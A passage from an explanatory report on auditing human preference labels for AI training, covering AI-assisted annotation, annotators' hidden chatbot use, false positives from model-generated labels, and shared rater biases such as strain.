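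The difference doesn't show whether the labels got better. To find that out, the developer needs reference answers for at least some of the items, or experts who judge the disputed items without knowing which condition each label came from. Annotators who have used the assistant for weeks may also have picked up its habits, so it helps to include some who never see it.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle personal information, collected an unassisted label for every item. Annotators submitted their labels, their preference and a written explanation before seeing an AI-written comparison of the two answers, and could then revise everything. Like the arrangement in *WhoSaidIt*, this preserves each person's own view but saves no time. Annotators who know help is coming may also put less effort into their first attempt.

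All of this depends on annotators not using AI when they are supposed to work alone. If a share s of them secretly use a chatbot that influences them as much as the official assistant does, the developer will measure:

measured effect = (1 − s) × true effect

If 30% of annotators do this, an 18-point effect shows up as 12.6 points. If everyone does it, the measured effect disappears and the assistant seems harmless. Asking annotators not to use AI is unlikely to be enough, since on Prolific such requests reduced its use only modestly. Supervising a small group in person would be more reliable. The developer could also ask for written reasons, as *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* did for 28% of its annotations, though a reason is better evidence of who wrote the text than of who made the choice.

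A small sample of this kind can be useful. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing on economics than another's, to see whether the models' labels led to the same conclusions as human labels. Even the best models' labels led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases.

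When there was no real difference, using 100 human labels alone produced a false positive about 10% of the time. Adding the models' labels for the rest of the data raised this to 30–40%, because the extra labels made the results look more precise but also introduced the models' consistent errors. Labels assigned at random produced false positives about 8% of the time, because random errors tend to hide differences rather than create them.

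Baumann and colleagues tried statistical methods that use human labels to correct for the models' errors. They concluded that human labels alone often work best for avoiding false positives, although one correction, confidence-driven inference, reduced the false positive rate to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. The corrections also missed many more real differences than simply mixing human and model labels did, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the best balance between false positives and missed differences.

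The models in this study are now old, and the researchers tested conclusions about groups of texts, not reward models. The result still supports paying for a modest number of independent human labels as an audit. It also gives another reason not to rely on agreement, because using the models was no safer on tasks where the human annotators agreed more.

### Biases that the whole workforce shares

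Developers usually test a reward model on labels held out of training. If the same workforce produced both the training and test labels, the test can't reveal a bias that the annotators share.

Suppose annotators label 1,000 held-out comparisons and choose the worse answer on 100 of them because it is longer. A reward model that has learned their bias perfectly will match all 1,000 labels, though it is right on only 900. A model that always prefers the better answer will match only 900 labels. A developer who compares the two models on these labels would pick the biased one. The same thing happens if the annotators all followed one assistant, and collecting more held-out labels from them won't reveal the problem.

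*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes an audit framework, dated September 2026, that has no results yet. It suggests that annotators under prolonged psychological strain, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm, may come to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately and hold back advice. Most of the evidence of such strain comes from content moderators, and nobody has shown that it changes preference labels.

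The framework describes the possible effect with a simple formula:

p′ = p + fd

Here p is the usual preference for an answer, f is the share of labels people give under strain, and d is how much strain changes their preference. If strain affects 20% of labels and raises the preference for a comforting answer by 15 points, a 50% preference becomes 53%. This shift is small for one pair, but training could amplify it if it occurs across thousands of similar conversations.

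Annotators who share working conditions may also make correlated judgements. In the paper's example, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and they provide about as much information as 48 independent people. The correlation doesn't increase the average bias, but it makes the bias harder to measure.

The proposed audit tests finished models, because outsiders can't see annotators' records. It uses 200 prompts, divided equally among traumatic events, loneliness, neutral questions, and borderline cases where a model might refuse or offer support. Researchers would collect at least five answers to each prompt and measure features such as how early the model offers comfort and how much it reassures rather than advises. A model that reassures more only when the user is distressed would fit the hypothesis better than one that is warm about everything.

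The planned pilot compares three versions of one small open model, taken from different stages of its training. GPT-4o supplied some of the preference judgements for that model, so the pilot could also show whether a style passes from an AI judge to the model it helps train. The pilot can't show that strained annotators caused the style. For that, researchers would need vendors' records of what each person read and chose, or an experiment that varies the working conditions.
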